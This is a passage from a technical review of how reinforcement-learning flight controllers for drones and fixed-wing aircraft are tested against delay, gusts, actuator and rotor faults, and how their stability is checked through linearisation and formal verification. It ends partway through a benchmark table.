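Delay nearly made the same Skywalker flights fail. In early flights, the aircraft oscillated so much, especially in pitch, that the researchers had to halve the policy's commands to keep it in the air. They suspected the simulator overstated the aircraft's natural damping, but cutting the simulated pitch damping to a tenth of its original value helped only somewhat.

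They then took a policy trained with their estimate of the real delay, 10 milliseconds, and flew it in simulation with longer delays but no other changes. It oscillated much as the real aircraft had. A new policy trained with a delay of 100 milliseconds almost eliminated the oscillation in flight, although the researchers believed the real delay was far shorter. Training with too much delay seems to have given the policy a margin against other errors in the simulator too.

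A long delay makes memory more important. At 50 commands a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds means that five commands have left the controller but not yet taken effect. The policy received the ten most recent sets of measurements, including its own earlier commands. In simulation, a version that received only the latest set never learned to hold the aircraft steady reliably.

Wada and colleagues studied delay more systematically in a wind tunnel. They mounted half of a foam model aircraft on the tunnel wall so that it could only pitch. The policy moved the elevator 20 times a second to follow a target angle that changed between 0°, 5° and −5°. The researchers trained networks with assumed delays of 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds. They tested all 25 networks in simulation, then chose eight and flew each in the tunnel at constant wind speeds between 10 and 20 m/s.

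Networks trained with short delays tended to oscillate, mainly at higher wind speeds. Those trained with long delays did not oscillate, but at low wind speeds they could settle well away from the target. Wada and colleagues attribute these offsets to friction in the shaft, which the training simulator left out. These networks moved the elevator gently, and at 10 m/s the force was sometimes too weak to turn the shaft. More aggressive networks could overcome the friction, but they tolerated less delay.

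Most commands took about 15 milliseconds to reach the elevator's electronics, but the pattern of oscillations suggested a surprisingly long effective delay of 200 to 300 milliseconds, including mechanical effects such as flexing in the linkage. Simulations with a delay of 250 milliseconds reproduced most of the oscillations. Training with only the communication delay would have accounted for less than a tenth of the effective delay.

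A short calculation with the measured properties of the tunnel model shows why the oscillations appeared at high wind speeds. Left alone, the model pitches back and forth at a natural frequency proportional to airspeed:

ω = V √(ρSc|C_Mα| / 2I) ≈ 0.238V

Here V is the airspeed, ρ is the air density, S is the wing area, c is the wing's chord (front-to-back width), C_Mα measures how strongly the airflow pushes the nose back into line, and I is the moment of inertia. The frequency is about 2.4 radians per second at 10 m/s and 4.8 at 20 m/s. For a controller working near that frequency, a 250-millisecond delay adds about 34° of phase lag at 10 m/s and 68° at 20 m/s. The elevator's force also grows with the square of airspeed, so it is four times as strong at 20 m/s as at 10 m/s.

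Airspeed and delay therefore also need to be tested together on full aircraft. ArduPlane reduces its control deflections as airspeed rises because the controls become more powerful. Bøhn and colleagues found that their flight-tested policy had not learned to do this. At 26 m/s, the highest starting airspeed in the policy's training, the Skywalker's control surfaces are about twice as powerful as at cruising speed. A delay that causes no trouble at cruising speed could cause oscillation in a dive or a strong headwind gust.

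### Disturbances of a different shape

The wind tests above varied disturbance strength much more than its pattern over time. Beckers and Eldredge (2024), in *Deep reinforcement learning of airfoil pitch control in a highly disturbed environment*, varied the pattern and kept the strength roughly the same. They simulated a flat plate in an airflow that accelerated up or down, and trained policies to pitch the plate so that its lift stayed near zero. Smooth disturbances were sums of waves with different frequencies, while impulsive ones consisted of up to 20 sudden jumps or brief spikes at random times.

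They trained ten policies on each type of disturbance, smooth and impulsive, then tested every policy for 100 episodes on each type. They also designed a linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller for comparison, a classical linear design that estimates unmeasured quantities and calculates the best response to them. When tested on the type they had trained on, the policies did better than this controller for smooth disturbances and about as well for impulsive ones. They did worse on the other type, and one of the 20 policies became unstable, which could easily have been missed in an average over all ten policies of its kind.

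This result is striking because the simulated airflow was linear. If a linear controller stabilises such a system and the actuators stay within their limits, any bounded disturbance produces a bounded response, whatever the disturbance's shape. A neural policy has no such guarantee, because an unfamiliar disturbance can push the system into states where the policy's local gain is too high.

The policies may also have learned to predict the disturbance. A smooth wave that is rising now will probably still be rising at the next step, but a sudden jump comes without warning. Beckers and Eldredge suggest that a policy could exploit such regularities. In their experiments, access to one earlier observation helped much more with smooth disturbances than with impulsive ones, which fits this explanation. A policy that relies on prediction would respond wrongly when the pattern changed.

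The researchers trained ten more policies on both types of disturbance, choosing smooth or impulsive at random for each episode. These policies did slightly worse on each type than policies trained only on that type. However, their worst results were considerably better than those of single-type policies tested on the other type, which is probably a good trade-off for an aircraft.

Policies can also cope with disturbances well beyond those in their training. In a more realistic simulation of airflow, Beckers and Eldredge trained policies on pairs of gusts, where each gust was a small pair of vortices. They then tested the policies on three gusts at the greatest strength used in training. The score below has a maximum of 100 and falls with unwanted lift and abrupt commands.

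| Controller | Score, two average gusts | Lift error, two average gusts | Score, three strong gusts | Lift error, three strong gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 0.247 | −77.2 | 1.063 |
| Proportional, medium gain | 76.5 | 0.082 | −82.8 | 0.965 |
| Proportional, high gain | 63.1 | 0.057 | −209.0 | 0.787 |
| Policy without pressure sensors | 79.4 | 0.077 | 0.1 | 0.489 |
| Policy with pressure sensors | 84.5 | 0.056 | −26.3 | 0.637 |

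In the strong gusts, both kinds of policy reduced the lift error more than any version of the proportional controller, which responds in proportion to the measured lift. A better classical design might have narrowed the gap. The pressure sensors helped in ordinary gusts but hurt in extreme ones, possibly because the policies that used them had not finished learning. Comparing the two policies only in ordinary gusts would therefore have favoured the one that did worse in extreme gusts. The simulated flow was two-dimensional and far more viscous, relative to its speed and size, than the air around a drone's wing, so the numbers do not carry over to real aircraft.

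### A more accurate simulator or a wider range

When a test exposes a gap between simulation and reality, designers can improve the simulator or train the policy to tolerate a range of errors. Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor (2022) compared these approaches on the same wind-tunnel model in *Sim-to-real transfer for fixed-wing uncrewed aerial vehicle*. They trained one controller with simple linear aerodynamics, one with friction added, and one with the same linear aerodynamics but randomised coefficients, most of which varied by up to 40% either way. They trained all three with a delay of around 100 milliseconds.

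The linear controller settled off target at 10 m/s and oscillated at 20 m/s. The randomised and friction-trained controllers followed the target at both speeds, although the randomised one responded a little more slowly. Randomising the aerodynamics had prepared it for friction, even though its simulator contained none. The friction-trained controller's success suggests that part of the apparent delay in the 2021 experiments was really friction, although the training algorithm and reward had changed too.

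The researchers then changed the model without retraining any controller. They added weights to the shaft, doubled the elevator's area, or deflected the aileron by 40°. Only the randomised controller coped with all three changes. The friction-trained controller oscillated at 20 m/s with the added weights or the larger elevator, and could not correct the offset caused by the aileron.

The elevator movements help to explain the difference. The linear controller moved the elevator in almost the same way on every version of the model, even when the pitch angle was clearly wrong. It had in effect memorised one elevator angle for each pitch angle, but the correct angle for 5° of pitch ranged from about −19° with the larger elevator to −33° with the deflected aileron. The randomised controller, which had memory, came close to the right value in each case, because no single memorised angle would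 have worked during its training.

Wada and colleagues point out that some of the changes exceeded the randomisation range. With the added weights, for example, the elevator's coefficient was 1.48 times its original value, above the training limit of 1.4. But the moment of inertia was also 1.32 times as large, and the aircraft's response depends on the ratio of the two, which rose by only 12%. Most of the modified models were therefore within the training range for this ratio. The controller's success despite unmodelled friction is stronger evidence that it can work outside its training conditions. The tests also kept the wind constant during each run, so they did not measure performance in gusts.

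Small errors in the simulator can have larger consequences near a stall. In *Improvements in learning to control perched landings*, Fletcher, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained policies to land a small aircraft like a bird. The aircraft starts 40 metres from the landing point and 5 metres above it, with its engine off. The policy controls the elevator and wing sweep, and deliberately stalls the aircraft to lose nearly all its speed just before touchdown. Training took place in a simulator based on wind-tunnel data, with steady winds and gusts.

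Policies that beat the baseline in simulation generally beat it in flight too, so the simulator was useful for choosing between them. But some policies that performed well in simulation stalled too early in flight. The reward may have contributed to this because it is given only at touchdown, and only if the aircraft is close to the target, level and almost stationary, which encourages flight near the stall. If the real wing stalls slightly sooner than the simulated one, the aircraft drops before it reaches the landing point. Varying the wind in training would not correct an error in the stall model. In earlier work, however, Fletcher and colleagues saw better real landings after adding wind and gusts to training, so randomising the weather helped with a different part of the gap between simulation and flight.

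### Why unseen wind is easier than unseen delay

A gust moves the aircraft into a new state but leaves the effect of its controls largely unchanged. The 2019 Skywalker policy had trained from widely varied starting attitudes and airspeeds, so recovering from a gust was much like starting a training episode. The later policy started from a narrower range of attitudes, but its training included turbulence throughout.

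Delay changes the relation between a command and its result, and a controller cannot detect this change from any single measurement. Unlike a gust, delay affects every step, even in calm air. A change in the pattern of a disturbance does not alter the effect of the controls, but it can make a learned prediction wrong or drive the policy into states where its gain is too high.

This explanation is inferred from several separate experiments, none of which tested one policy against all three kinds of change. It would be easy to test in simulation. If tolerance of gusts comes from varied starting states, policies trained in still air from nearly level flight should fail in much weaker turbulence than the 2019 policy did, while their tolerance of delay should hardly differ.

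## Testing with failed motors and control surfaces

A fault, like an unmodelled delay, changes what a command does. But faults often happen suddenly in flight, and some leave an aircraft that no controller could save. A useful test therefore separates the limits of the controller from those of the damaged aircraft.

### What different faults change

| Fault | Effect on the aircraft | What the controller has to do |
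|---|---|---|
| Lost effectiveness | The same deflection produces less force | Deflect the surface further |
| Stuck surface | One control is gone, and it pushes constantly in one direction | Hold the other surfaces off-centre |
| Oscillating surface | The unwanted push keeps changing | Keep correcting, without falling behind |
| Lost motor on a quadcopter | The aircraft topples and starts to spin | Rebalance the remaining rotors and give up control of heading |
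| Ice | Less maximum lift and more drag | Add power and stay further from the stall |
| Centre of gravity too far back | Less natural stability in pitch | Find a new elevator position and avoid overcorrecting |

Lost effectiveness is often the mildest of these failures. In the earlier pitch-loop example, a 70% loss lowers the loop gain from 20 to 6 per second. The loop stays stable but responds about a third as fast. An aircraft that is unstable without its controller is more vulnerable, because it needs a minimum gain to stay in the air.

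### Faults that no controller could survive

Control authority is the range of forces and moments that the working actuators can still produce. A damaged aircraft can keep flying only if forces and moments within that range can balance it, with enough left over to handle gusts.

A stuck aileron shows how quickly authority can run out. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, model the combined effect of the two ailerons as

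δ_eff = ½(λ + u),

where λ is the position of the stuck aileron and u that of the working one, both as fractions of full deflection. Normally δ_eff can range from −1 to 1. If one aileron sticks at λ = 0.5, the range is −0.25 to 0.75, so the aircraft keeps only a quarter of its roll authority in one direction. At λ = 1 the range is 0 to 1. The working aileron can then just cancel the stuck one, but it has nothing left to oppose a gust that rolls the aircraft the same way.

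A quadcopter that loses a rotor has a similar limit. To stay level, it has to nearly stop the rotor diagonally opposite, which leaves two rotors to carry the whole weight. The drone cannot hold its height this way if the full thrust of all four rotors is less than twice its weight. The two remaining rotors also turn in the same direction, so the drone spins.

Testers can calculate whether a balanced state exists for each fault, but the aircraft also has to reach that state before it hits the ground. They can check this in simulation with a reference controller that receives the exact fault, the full aircraft model and unlimited computing time. If the reference controller saves the aircraft from the same starting state, a crash under the policy is the policy's failure. If the reference controller also crashes, the fault was probably unsurvivable, although a better one might have saved the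 aircraft. Repeating the test with increasingly severe faults shows where the policy fails and where the aircraft itself becomes unflyable. Some of the studies below include parts of this procedure, but none ran all of it.

### Six untrained failures on a simulated jet

Dally and van Kampen trained their Cessna Citation policies only on an undamaged aircraft with no failures, starting at an altitude of 2,000 metres and a speed of 90 m/s. They then introduced six failures in simulation without changing the networks.

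| Failure | Response | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Rudder jammed at −15° | Ailerons and elevator settled at new positions | About 15° in roll and 5° in pitch, plus a large sideslip |
| Ailerons 70% less effective | Aileron deflection more than doubled | Almost none |
| Elevator limited to ±2.5° | Maximum pitch rate roughly halved | Small |
| Partial loss of the tail, with elevator effectiveness and pitch damping down 70% | Elevator deflection quadrupled | Large in pitch and altitude |
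| Ice, with maximum lift down 30% and more drag | Elevator deflection doubled and airspeed fell by 13% | About 20 m in altitude |
| 300 kg of cargo moved to the back of the cabin | Elevator moved to a rarely used position | Constant in pitch, and large in altitude when descending |

The aircraft stayed stable in every case. With the jammed rudder, it also completed its climb because the guidance policy commanded a higher pitch angle, which compensated for the inner loop's error.

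Part of the explanation may be that the inner-loop policy commands a small change in each surface's position, not the position itself. While an error persists, the policy can keep adding deflection, much like the integral term in a PID controller, which would help it compensate for weakened ailerons. It does not remove every error, because it also observes the current surface positions and can learn to stop at a familiar one. Dally and van Kampen give a similar explanation for the cargo shift. The policy receives the pitch error but not the pitch angle, and had probably learned to associate that elevator position with a steep dive.

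The policies could also handle more powerful control surfaces. At 140 m/s they are about 2.4 times as powerful as at 90 m/s, yet the average tracking error on the undamaged aircraft fell from 2.64% to 1.95%.

Dally and van Kampen also trained a separate inner-loop policy on each failure, which helps to show what the damaged aircraft could do. The policy trained with the rudder jammed tracked roll and pitch almost normally but still had a large sideslip. The original policy's roll and pitch errors were therefore avoidable, but its sideslip probably was not. This comparison is rough because the retrained policy no longer had to control sideslip or the rudder. The policy trained on icing had a larger altitude error than the original policy, so these failure-specific policies are not a reliable guide to the best possible result.

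These results are the broadest evidence here that a policy can handle faults it was not trained on, but only about seven of the 27 training runs (26%) produced a pair of policies that flew the undamaged aircraft acceptably. Other successful pairs might not have tolerated the same faults. The failure tests also assumed perfect sensors, and a conventional auto-throttle controlled the airspeed. Dally and van Kampen compare their results with published ones for other controllers, but they did not fly a classical controller through the same six failures, so the tests do not show that one would do worse.

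### Uneven and missing rotors

*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* directly compares a learned policy with model predictive control on a drone that tilts its rotors as it lands. Both can perform the manoeuvre. To simulate worn motors or a weak battery, the study multiplied the thrust and moment coefficients of the four rotors by 0.8, 0.9, 0.85 and 1.1. It then applied different sideways forces to the simulated drone during its descent.

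The policy still recovered from considerable pushes, though from a smaller range than with healthy rotors. Model predictive control failed in almost every test. Training had scaled all four rotors together by up to 20%, so it had included rotors this weak, but never rotors of unequal strength.

The drone probably had enough control authority left to fly. With four healthy rotors, its maximum thrust is twice its weight. The rotors have to produce about the same thrust to keep the drone level and stop it from spinning, so the weakest one limits the total to about 1.6 times the drone's weight. By this rough calculation, the maximum rotor tilt at which the drone can hold its height falls from 60° to about 51°.

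Model predictive control had a large disadvantage because its model didn't include the fault. The researchers expect that it would do much better if it estimated the fault and updated its model. It also didn't account for motor lag or observation delay, whereas the policy was trained with both. With healthy rotors, the results were more mixed. The policy recovered almost perfectly from pushes up to five or six times the maximum thrust of one rotor, but failed beyond that. Model predictive control survived some stronger pushes but often landed too hard.

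The researchers pushed the healthy drone from only one quarter of the possible directions, reasoning that its symmetry made the others redundant. The fault test appears to have used the same directions, but uneven rotors break that symmetry, so pushes from the other sides could give different results.

Both controllers landed the real drone successfully, but these flights did not include a fault. The closest flight evidence is *RAPTOR*'s test with mismatched propellers, which was also a type of condition absent from training. Those propellers still worked, so the test was milder than a motor failure.

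Losing a rotor completely is much harder. Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025), in *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on this fault in simulation. It kept a quadcopter near its target height for 170 seconds, the full length of an episode, though the drone was free to drift and spin. That flight was the best of about 130,000 training episodes, and the simulation ignored air resistance on the body. Because the network had trained on this fault, the result shows that a network can learn to fly with three rotors, but not that a policy trained without the fault would survive it.

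Habib and colleagues also tested a controller based on dynamic programming, which searches for the best action at each step using a model of the drone. When the spin became too fast, this controller briefly shut down the two main lifting rotors and ran the third at full speed to slow the rotation. The drone lost height, then climbed again. Training a policy to keep its heading and height at all times would be unlikely to produce such a manoeuvre. Habib and colleagues also list several classical controllers that can handle this fault, including one from 2014 for the loss of more than one propeller.

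### Giving the controller information about the fault

Another approach is to give the controller data on which part has failed. Marquis and Farhood tested it on a simulated small fixed-wing aircraft following a path in wind and turbulence. The controller receives two numbers for each of the two ailerons and the rudder, one indicating whether the surface is stuck and the other giving its position.

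The simplest way to use these numbers is to add them to the policy's other observations. For any given fault, they then shift the input of each neuron in the first layer by a fixed amount. The alternative is a hypernetwork, a second neural network that converts the six numbers into adjustments to the policy. One version, called FiLM, changes a layer's calculation from tanh(Wh + b) to

tanh(s ⊙ (Wh + b) + t).

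Here h is the layer's input, W and b are its usual weights and offsets, and ⊙ means multiplication neuron by neuron. The hypernetwork supplies the scales s and shifts t. A fault can therefore directly change how strongly each neuron responds, which suits this problem because the right control gain depends on what has failed. Another version, LoRA, adds a fault-dependent correction to the weight matrix W.

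PPO trained each policy and its hypernetwork together. In training, surfaces stuck at 0, 25% or 50% of full deflection in either direction, sometimes partway through an episode. Marquis and Farhood left out larger deflections because some would have made the path impossible to follow. They then ran two sets of tests, with 1,000 episodes in each:

- In one set, surfaces stuck at the trained positions or at values in between, such as 12.5% and 37.5%. These intermediate faults were new only in size, and still within the trained range.
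- In the other, a surface oscillated for 1 to 10 seconds, jumping to a new position every 0.2 to 1 second. This was new in kind. It was also partly new in size, since the surface could reach 70% of full deflection.

The table gives path errors in metres. The average maximum is the average of the largest error in each episode.

| Surface | Policy | Stuck: mean error | Stuck: average maximum | Oscillating: mean error | Oscillating: average maximum |
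|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right aileron | Added inputs | 3.62 | 8.44 | 4.30 | 11.13 |
| Right aileron | FiLM | 1.71 | 5.22 | 4.21 | 9.76 |
| Right aileron | LoRA | 2.21 | 6.09 | 2.37 | 6.88 |
| Left aileron | Added inputs | 3.71 | 8.75 | 5.39 | 14.65 |
| Left aileron | FiLM | 1.76 | 5.72 | 3.87 | 9.48 |
| Left aileron | LoRA | 2.10 | 5.66 | 3.03 | 8.14 |
| Rudder | Added inputs | 4.29 | 11.60 | 30.50 | 79.41 |
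| Rudder | FiLM | 2.56 | 9.64 | 7.69 | 18.70 |
| Rudder | LoRA | 3.52 | 9.74 | 7.47 | 20.09 |

All three policies handled stuck surfaces, but they differed widely when the rudder oscillated. The worst error was 160 metres for the policy with added inputs and no more than 30 metres for either hypernetwork policy. In its worst episode, the policy with added inputs climbed nearly 40 metres too high. In the same conditions, the FiLM policy moved the ailerons much more, using roll to help control yaw. In another episode, the policy with added inputs also gained height, but it returned to the path once the rudder worked again.

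The oscillating rudder differed from the stuck faults used in training mainly because it switched position repeatedly. The controller sent 25 commands a second, and the rudder held each position for 5 to 25 control steps. The controller always received the current position, so at any moment the fault resembled a stuck fault from training. A real surface that vibrates several times a second would be a harder test.

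The advantage also depended on design choices whose effects would have been hard to predict. The FiLM policy in the table also had a hypernetwork for its critic. Without that hypernetwork, its average maximum error with an oscillating rudder was 43.7 metres. Giving a LoRA policy's critic a hypernetwork raised the same error from 31.1 to 48.7 metres. LoRA's rank setting limits how complex its corrections can be. Ranks of 32 and 64 worked well, but at 48 the error exceeded 150 metres, worse than with added inputs. The main comparison used the best policy of each type, and Marquis and Farhood tried more hypernetwork designs than designs with added inputs, which probably favours the hypernetworks.

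### If the fault information is wrong

Marquis and Farhood assume that the controller always receives correct information, for example from sensors that compare each surface's position with its command. They did not test errors in this information, so the likely consequences must be inferred from their model.

If the right aileron is stuck at −0.5 but the controller receives +0.5, the controller would tend to hold the left aileron near −0.5 to cancel the reported deflection. The combined deflection would then be ½(−0.5 − 0.5) = −0.5, half of a full roll command, when it should be near zero. Feedback from the growing roll error might correct this, but the network's adjustments for the reported deflection would work against that correction.

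A false report that the rudder is stuck could be harmful, because the working rudder will follow a poorly trained command. Whenever the rudder was stuck in training, the policy's rudder command had no effect on the aircraft. The reward discouraged sudden or extreme commands, but the policy had no way to learn which command would help. If a fault is missed, the controller would keep using settings for a surface that no longer responds. Late information could also cause trouble, since some positions in the oscillation tests lasted only 0.2 seconds, as long as the delay itself.

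A hypernetwork that is less sensitive to its inputs should limit the effect of errors in the fault information. Marquis and Farhood calculated an upper bound on how much the hypernetwork's output can change per unit change in that information. The bound fell from 28.4 at rank 8 to 3.7 at rank 64, and the aircraft generally flew better with the less sensitive hypernetworks. If a sensor misreports a stuck position by 0.1, the output can change by at most 2.84 at rank 8 and 0.37 at rank 64. A false alarm changes an input by a full unit, ten times as much. The bound also does not directly limit the change in the aircraft's commands.

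Testers could check how a policy handles bad fault information by deliberately supplying missed faults, false alarms, wrong positions and late reports, then comparing the results with those of a policy that receives no fault information. The same checks would matter if a fault report triggered a handover to a simpler controller. Dally and van Kampen's policies avoid the problem because they receive no fault reports, though this lack of information may explain some of their large remaining errors.

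### Training a population of policies

Training many different policies might produce some that happen to suit a fault. Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a simulated Citation. They combined an evolutionary algorithm with TD3, a relative of SAC that trains a policy without built-in randomness. Each generation works as follows:

1. Every policy in a population of 10 or 50 flies several episodes, and its total reward becomes its score.
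2. The software repeatedly compares three policies and favours the one with the best score.
3. It creates new policies from pairs of good ones. In each situation, the new network learns to copy whichever parent's command the critic rates higher.
4. It makes random changes to the weights of other policies, with smaller changes to weights that strongly affect commands near a stall or in a very steep bank.
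5. TD3 trains one further policy on the whole population's experience, and a copy of it replaces the policy with the lowest score.

The tests used six faults similar to Dally and van Kampen's, and all were again new in kind because training had included no faults. The best policy from the population of 50 had significantly lower errors than a separately trained TD3 policy on four of them: ice, a shifted centre of gravity, limited ailerons and a limited elevator. With a weakened elevator its error was 6.4% lower, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.1). The paper's conclusion nevertheless lists this as a fifth significant improvement. With a jammed rudder, TD3 had the lower error by 6.1%. That error includes sideslip caused by the jammed rudder, much of which may have been unavoidable, so it is a weak measure of how well either policy controlled the rest of the aircraft.

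The two policies differed most clearly when the ailerons could move only 1° either way, where the evolved policy's error was 45% lower than the TD3 policy's. The evolved policy's commands stayed within that limit, so the fault hardly affected it. The TD3 policy made large, rapid movements and at one point commanded nearly 10°. Gentle control therefore helped the aircraft tolerate this fault, and a different way of encouraging smooth commands might have had some of the same benefit.

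Gavra and van Kampen appear to have picked the best policy separately for each fault. An aircraft in flight would need a way to choose without trying all 50 policies, a problem they leave to future work. The population also trained for five million steps, compared with one million for TD3. Some of its advantage may therefore come from longer training and from choosing policies after seeing how they performed.

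### Combining a trained policy with learning in flight

Hybrid controllers start with a policy trained in simulation and adjust it during flight. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia, 2026), a Delft master's thesis, proposes one for the Citation II. It trains the policy with RUN-DSAC, a version of SAC that estimates the range of possible returns as well as their average. Incremental dual heuristic programming (IDHP) then keeps adapting the policy as the aircraft's behaviour changes. IDHP is related to the online learning method that has flown on the real Citation II.

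According to the thesis's abstract, the combination keeps the trained policy's performance while adapting to faults in real time. The abstract gives no error figures and mentions no flight test. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Homola had tested RUN-DSAC without the online component on a simulated aircraft and reported better fault tolerance than with SAC.

Earlier hybrids give some idea of what the online component adds. Teirlinck and van Kampen combined SAC with IDHP in simulation and reported tracking improvements of 0.74% and 5.46% in two comparisons with SAC alone. In *Safe & Intelligent Control*, Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen (2025) paired IDHP with a later version of SAC and reported better control than earlier designs when the ailerons lost effectiveness.

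The gains from Teirlinck and van Kampen's hybrid look modest, given that the controller's behaviour can change after approval. When a fault is mild, a good trained policy may leave little for online learning to improve. If so, online learning would matter most for faults that the aircraft could survive but the policy handles badly. Testers could use the reference controller described earlier to look for those faults, then simulate each fault with online learning on and off. They would also need to count the cases in which online learning made control worse.

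## Checking stability and bounding the failure rate

Tests with faults, wind or added delay show how a policy flew in particular runs, but not how close it came to instability, whether a slightly different starting state would have caused a crash, or how often it will crash in service. Engineers can estimate the stability margin by approximating the policy with a linear controller. Formal verification can cover every starting state in a region, and a large number of random flights can put an upper bound on the crash rate.

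### Margins and handling qualities

Near a steady flight condition, a trained policy usually behaves much like a linear controller. Engineers can measure its local gains by changing each input slightly and recording how the command changes. If increasing the pitch-rate error by 0.1 degrees per second changes the commanded elevator rate by 0.5 degrees per second, the local gain from that input is 5. Engineers can then combine these gains with a linear model of the aircraft at the same condition to calculate a phase margin, as in the earlier example with two drones.

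This takes little computation, so engineers can repeat it at hundreds of trim points and look for the smallest margin. A ReLU policy's gains can jump at the boundary between two linear pieces, so it is also worth checking states slightly to either side of each trim point.

Jansen and van Kampen (2025), in *Longitudinal Handling Qualities Evaluation for Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Flight Control*, used linearisation to assess handling qualities, which describe how an aircraft responds to its pilot. Their policy, trained with SAC, moves the elevator of a simulated Cessna Citation II. A reference model converts the pilot's command into an ideal pitch rate, which the policy tries to follow. They trained one version with the spatial smoothing penalty from CAPS and one without it, both at an altitude of 2,000 metres and a speed of 90 m/s. The assessment had four steps:

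1. Linearise the policy and combine it with linear models of the aircraft and the reference response.
2. Find a simpler model that responds almost identically between 0.1 and 10 radians per second, where pilots are most sensitive. It has only five parameters: gain, time constant, natural frequency, damping ratio and delay.
3. Compare these parameters with the limits in a US military standard. Level 1, the best rating, requires a damping ratio of 0.35 to 1.3, a natural frequency of at least 1 radian per second and a delay below 0.1 seconds.
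4. Calculate the control anticipation parameter, which is the initial pitch acceleration after a sudden command divided by the eventual change in load factor (the g-force on the aircraft). Level 1 requires a value from 0.28 to 3.42.

An aircraft feels sluggish if its control anticipation parameter is too low and oversensitive if it is too high, and either can lead the pilot to overcorrect. At 90 m/s, a steady pitch rate of 1 degree per second adds about 0.16 g, so Level 1 allows an initial pitch acceleration of 2.6 to 31 degrees per second squared. Quite different controllers can fall within that range.

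Jansen and van Kampen report Level 1 handling qualities in all six conditions they tested. The average tracking errors are less uniform:

| Condition | Policy without smoothing | Policy with smoothing | Linear controller, low gain | Linear controller, high gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m, 90 m/s (as in training) | 1.26% | 3.61% | 7.69% | 1.27% |
| 2,000 m, 140 m/s | 10.80% | 4.61% | 5.67% | 0.86% |
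| 5,000 m, 90 m/s | 10.13% | 4.46% | 8.35% | 1.48% |
| 5,000 m, 140 m/s | 16.82% | 4.30% | 6.03% | 0.96% |
| Centre of gravity 0.25 m further back | 9.49% | 5.48% | 5.76% | 0.96% |
| Centre of gravity 0.25 m further forward | 11.21% | 4.43% | 9.36% | 1.68% |

Without smoothing, the policy tracked poorly in every condition except its training condition, yet it received Level 1 ratings. Jansen's 2024 master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, explains that the ratings include only cases where the simpler model fitted well, so they do not reflect the poor tracking.

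The ratings also leave out sensor noise. When Jansen added realistic noise in the training condition, the unsmoothed policy's average elevator speed rose from 0.44 to 6.87 degrees per second, which would wear out the actuator. The smoothed policy's elevator speed hardly changed, though its tracking error more than doubled to 8.36%. The high-gain linear controller still tracked well but moved the elevator almost ten times as fast as it did without noise. A gain between the two linear settings might have been a better compromise, but Jansen did not test one.

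The smoothed policy therefore has acceptable handling qualities near trim, but these results give little reason to prefer it to a well-tuned linear controller. The policy figures also cover only successful training runs, which were 53% of runs with smoothing and 26% without. Jansen and van Kampen report no gain or phase margins, although they could have calculated them from the same linear models.

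### Large upsets

A linear model describes small departures from trim. How small they have to be depends on terms that linearisation throws away. Suppose a deviation x from trim changes according to

dx/dt = −x + x³/a².

Near zero the cubic term is negligible, so the linear model is dx/dt = −x, with the same stability margin, for every value of a. But the aircraft returns to trim only if x starts between −a and a. Outside that range, the deviation grows. Linear analysis at the trim point therefore can't distinguish an aircraft with a = 60° from one with a = 6°.

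Actuator limits can have a similar effect. The simulated Citation's elevator moves at up to 20 degrees per second, but it would need a peak speed of 50 degrees per second to swing 10° either way at a frequency of 5 radians per second. It therefore lags about 51° behind that command and moves less than two-thirds as far as commanded. A phase margin of 45° at trim does not account for this lag. Jansen's evaluation used pitch-rate commands of at most 1 degree per second, and even then the unsmoothed policy sometimes reached the elevator's speed limit.

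### Bounding a network's output

Formal verification can cover larger departures because it works with the full network and, in principle, with nonlinear aerodynamics. It calculates limits on the network's output that hold for every input in a chosen set.

Here is a constructed example with two ReLUs. The aircraft's pitch angle is between 0.5° and 1.5° above its target, and its pitch rate q is between −0.5 and 0.5 degrees per second. Writing θ for the pitch error, the network calculates

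z = θ + q,

h₁ = max(0, z), h₂ = max(0, z − 1),

u = −3h₁ + 2h₂,

where u is the commanded pitch acceleration in degrees per second squared. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through each line:

1. z lies between 0 and 2.
2. h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1.
3. −3h₁ lies between −6 and 0, and 2h₂ between 0 and 2, so u lies between −6 and 2.

The network's true output range is −4 to 0. The calculated range is twice as wide because it allows h₁ to be 0 while h₂ is 1, a combination that can never occur. The calculated limits are still valid because they contain every command the network can produce.

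The verifier puts these limits into the equations of motion to find the aircraft's next state. After a tenth of a second, the new pitch rate is q + 0.1u, which lies between −1.1 and 0.7 degrees per second. The new pitch error, θ + 0.1q, lies between 0.45° and 1.55°.

Suppose the pitch rate must never exceed 0.6. The upper limit of 0.7 is too high to prove this, although the true maximum is 0.2. The verifier can tighten the limits by splitting the problem at z = 1, where the second ReLU switches on. Below that point, u = −3z, which lies between −3 and 0. Above it, u = −z − 2, which lies between −4 and −3. The command is never positive, so the new pitch rate cannot exceed 0.5 and the requirement holds for this step.

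Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. Jansen's policy has two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs, which could in principle create 2¹²⁸ cases at every step. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) explains that researchers often use looser bounds because of computational limits. A safety proof from these bounds is valid for the model, but the method may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

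### Proofs over several seconds

Repeating the calculation at each time step gives a set containing every state the aircraft could reach at that step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the controller is safe in the model for the time covered. However, the error in the limits accumulates. In the example, the true range of pitch rates was 1.0 degree per second wide both before and after the step, but the first calculation gave a range 1.8 wide. Starting the next step from that wider range would make the limits looser still.

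Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduced this problem with a verifier that splits both the network's neurons and the range of possible states. Where simple boxes are too loose, it can also keep track of how the variables depend on each other across time steps. They tested it on benchmarks from a verification competition, which Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. Three involve flight or control of attitude:

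| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Proved safe in 3.5 s of computing |
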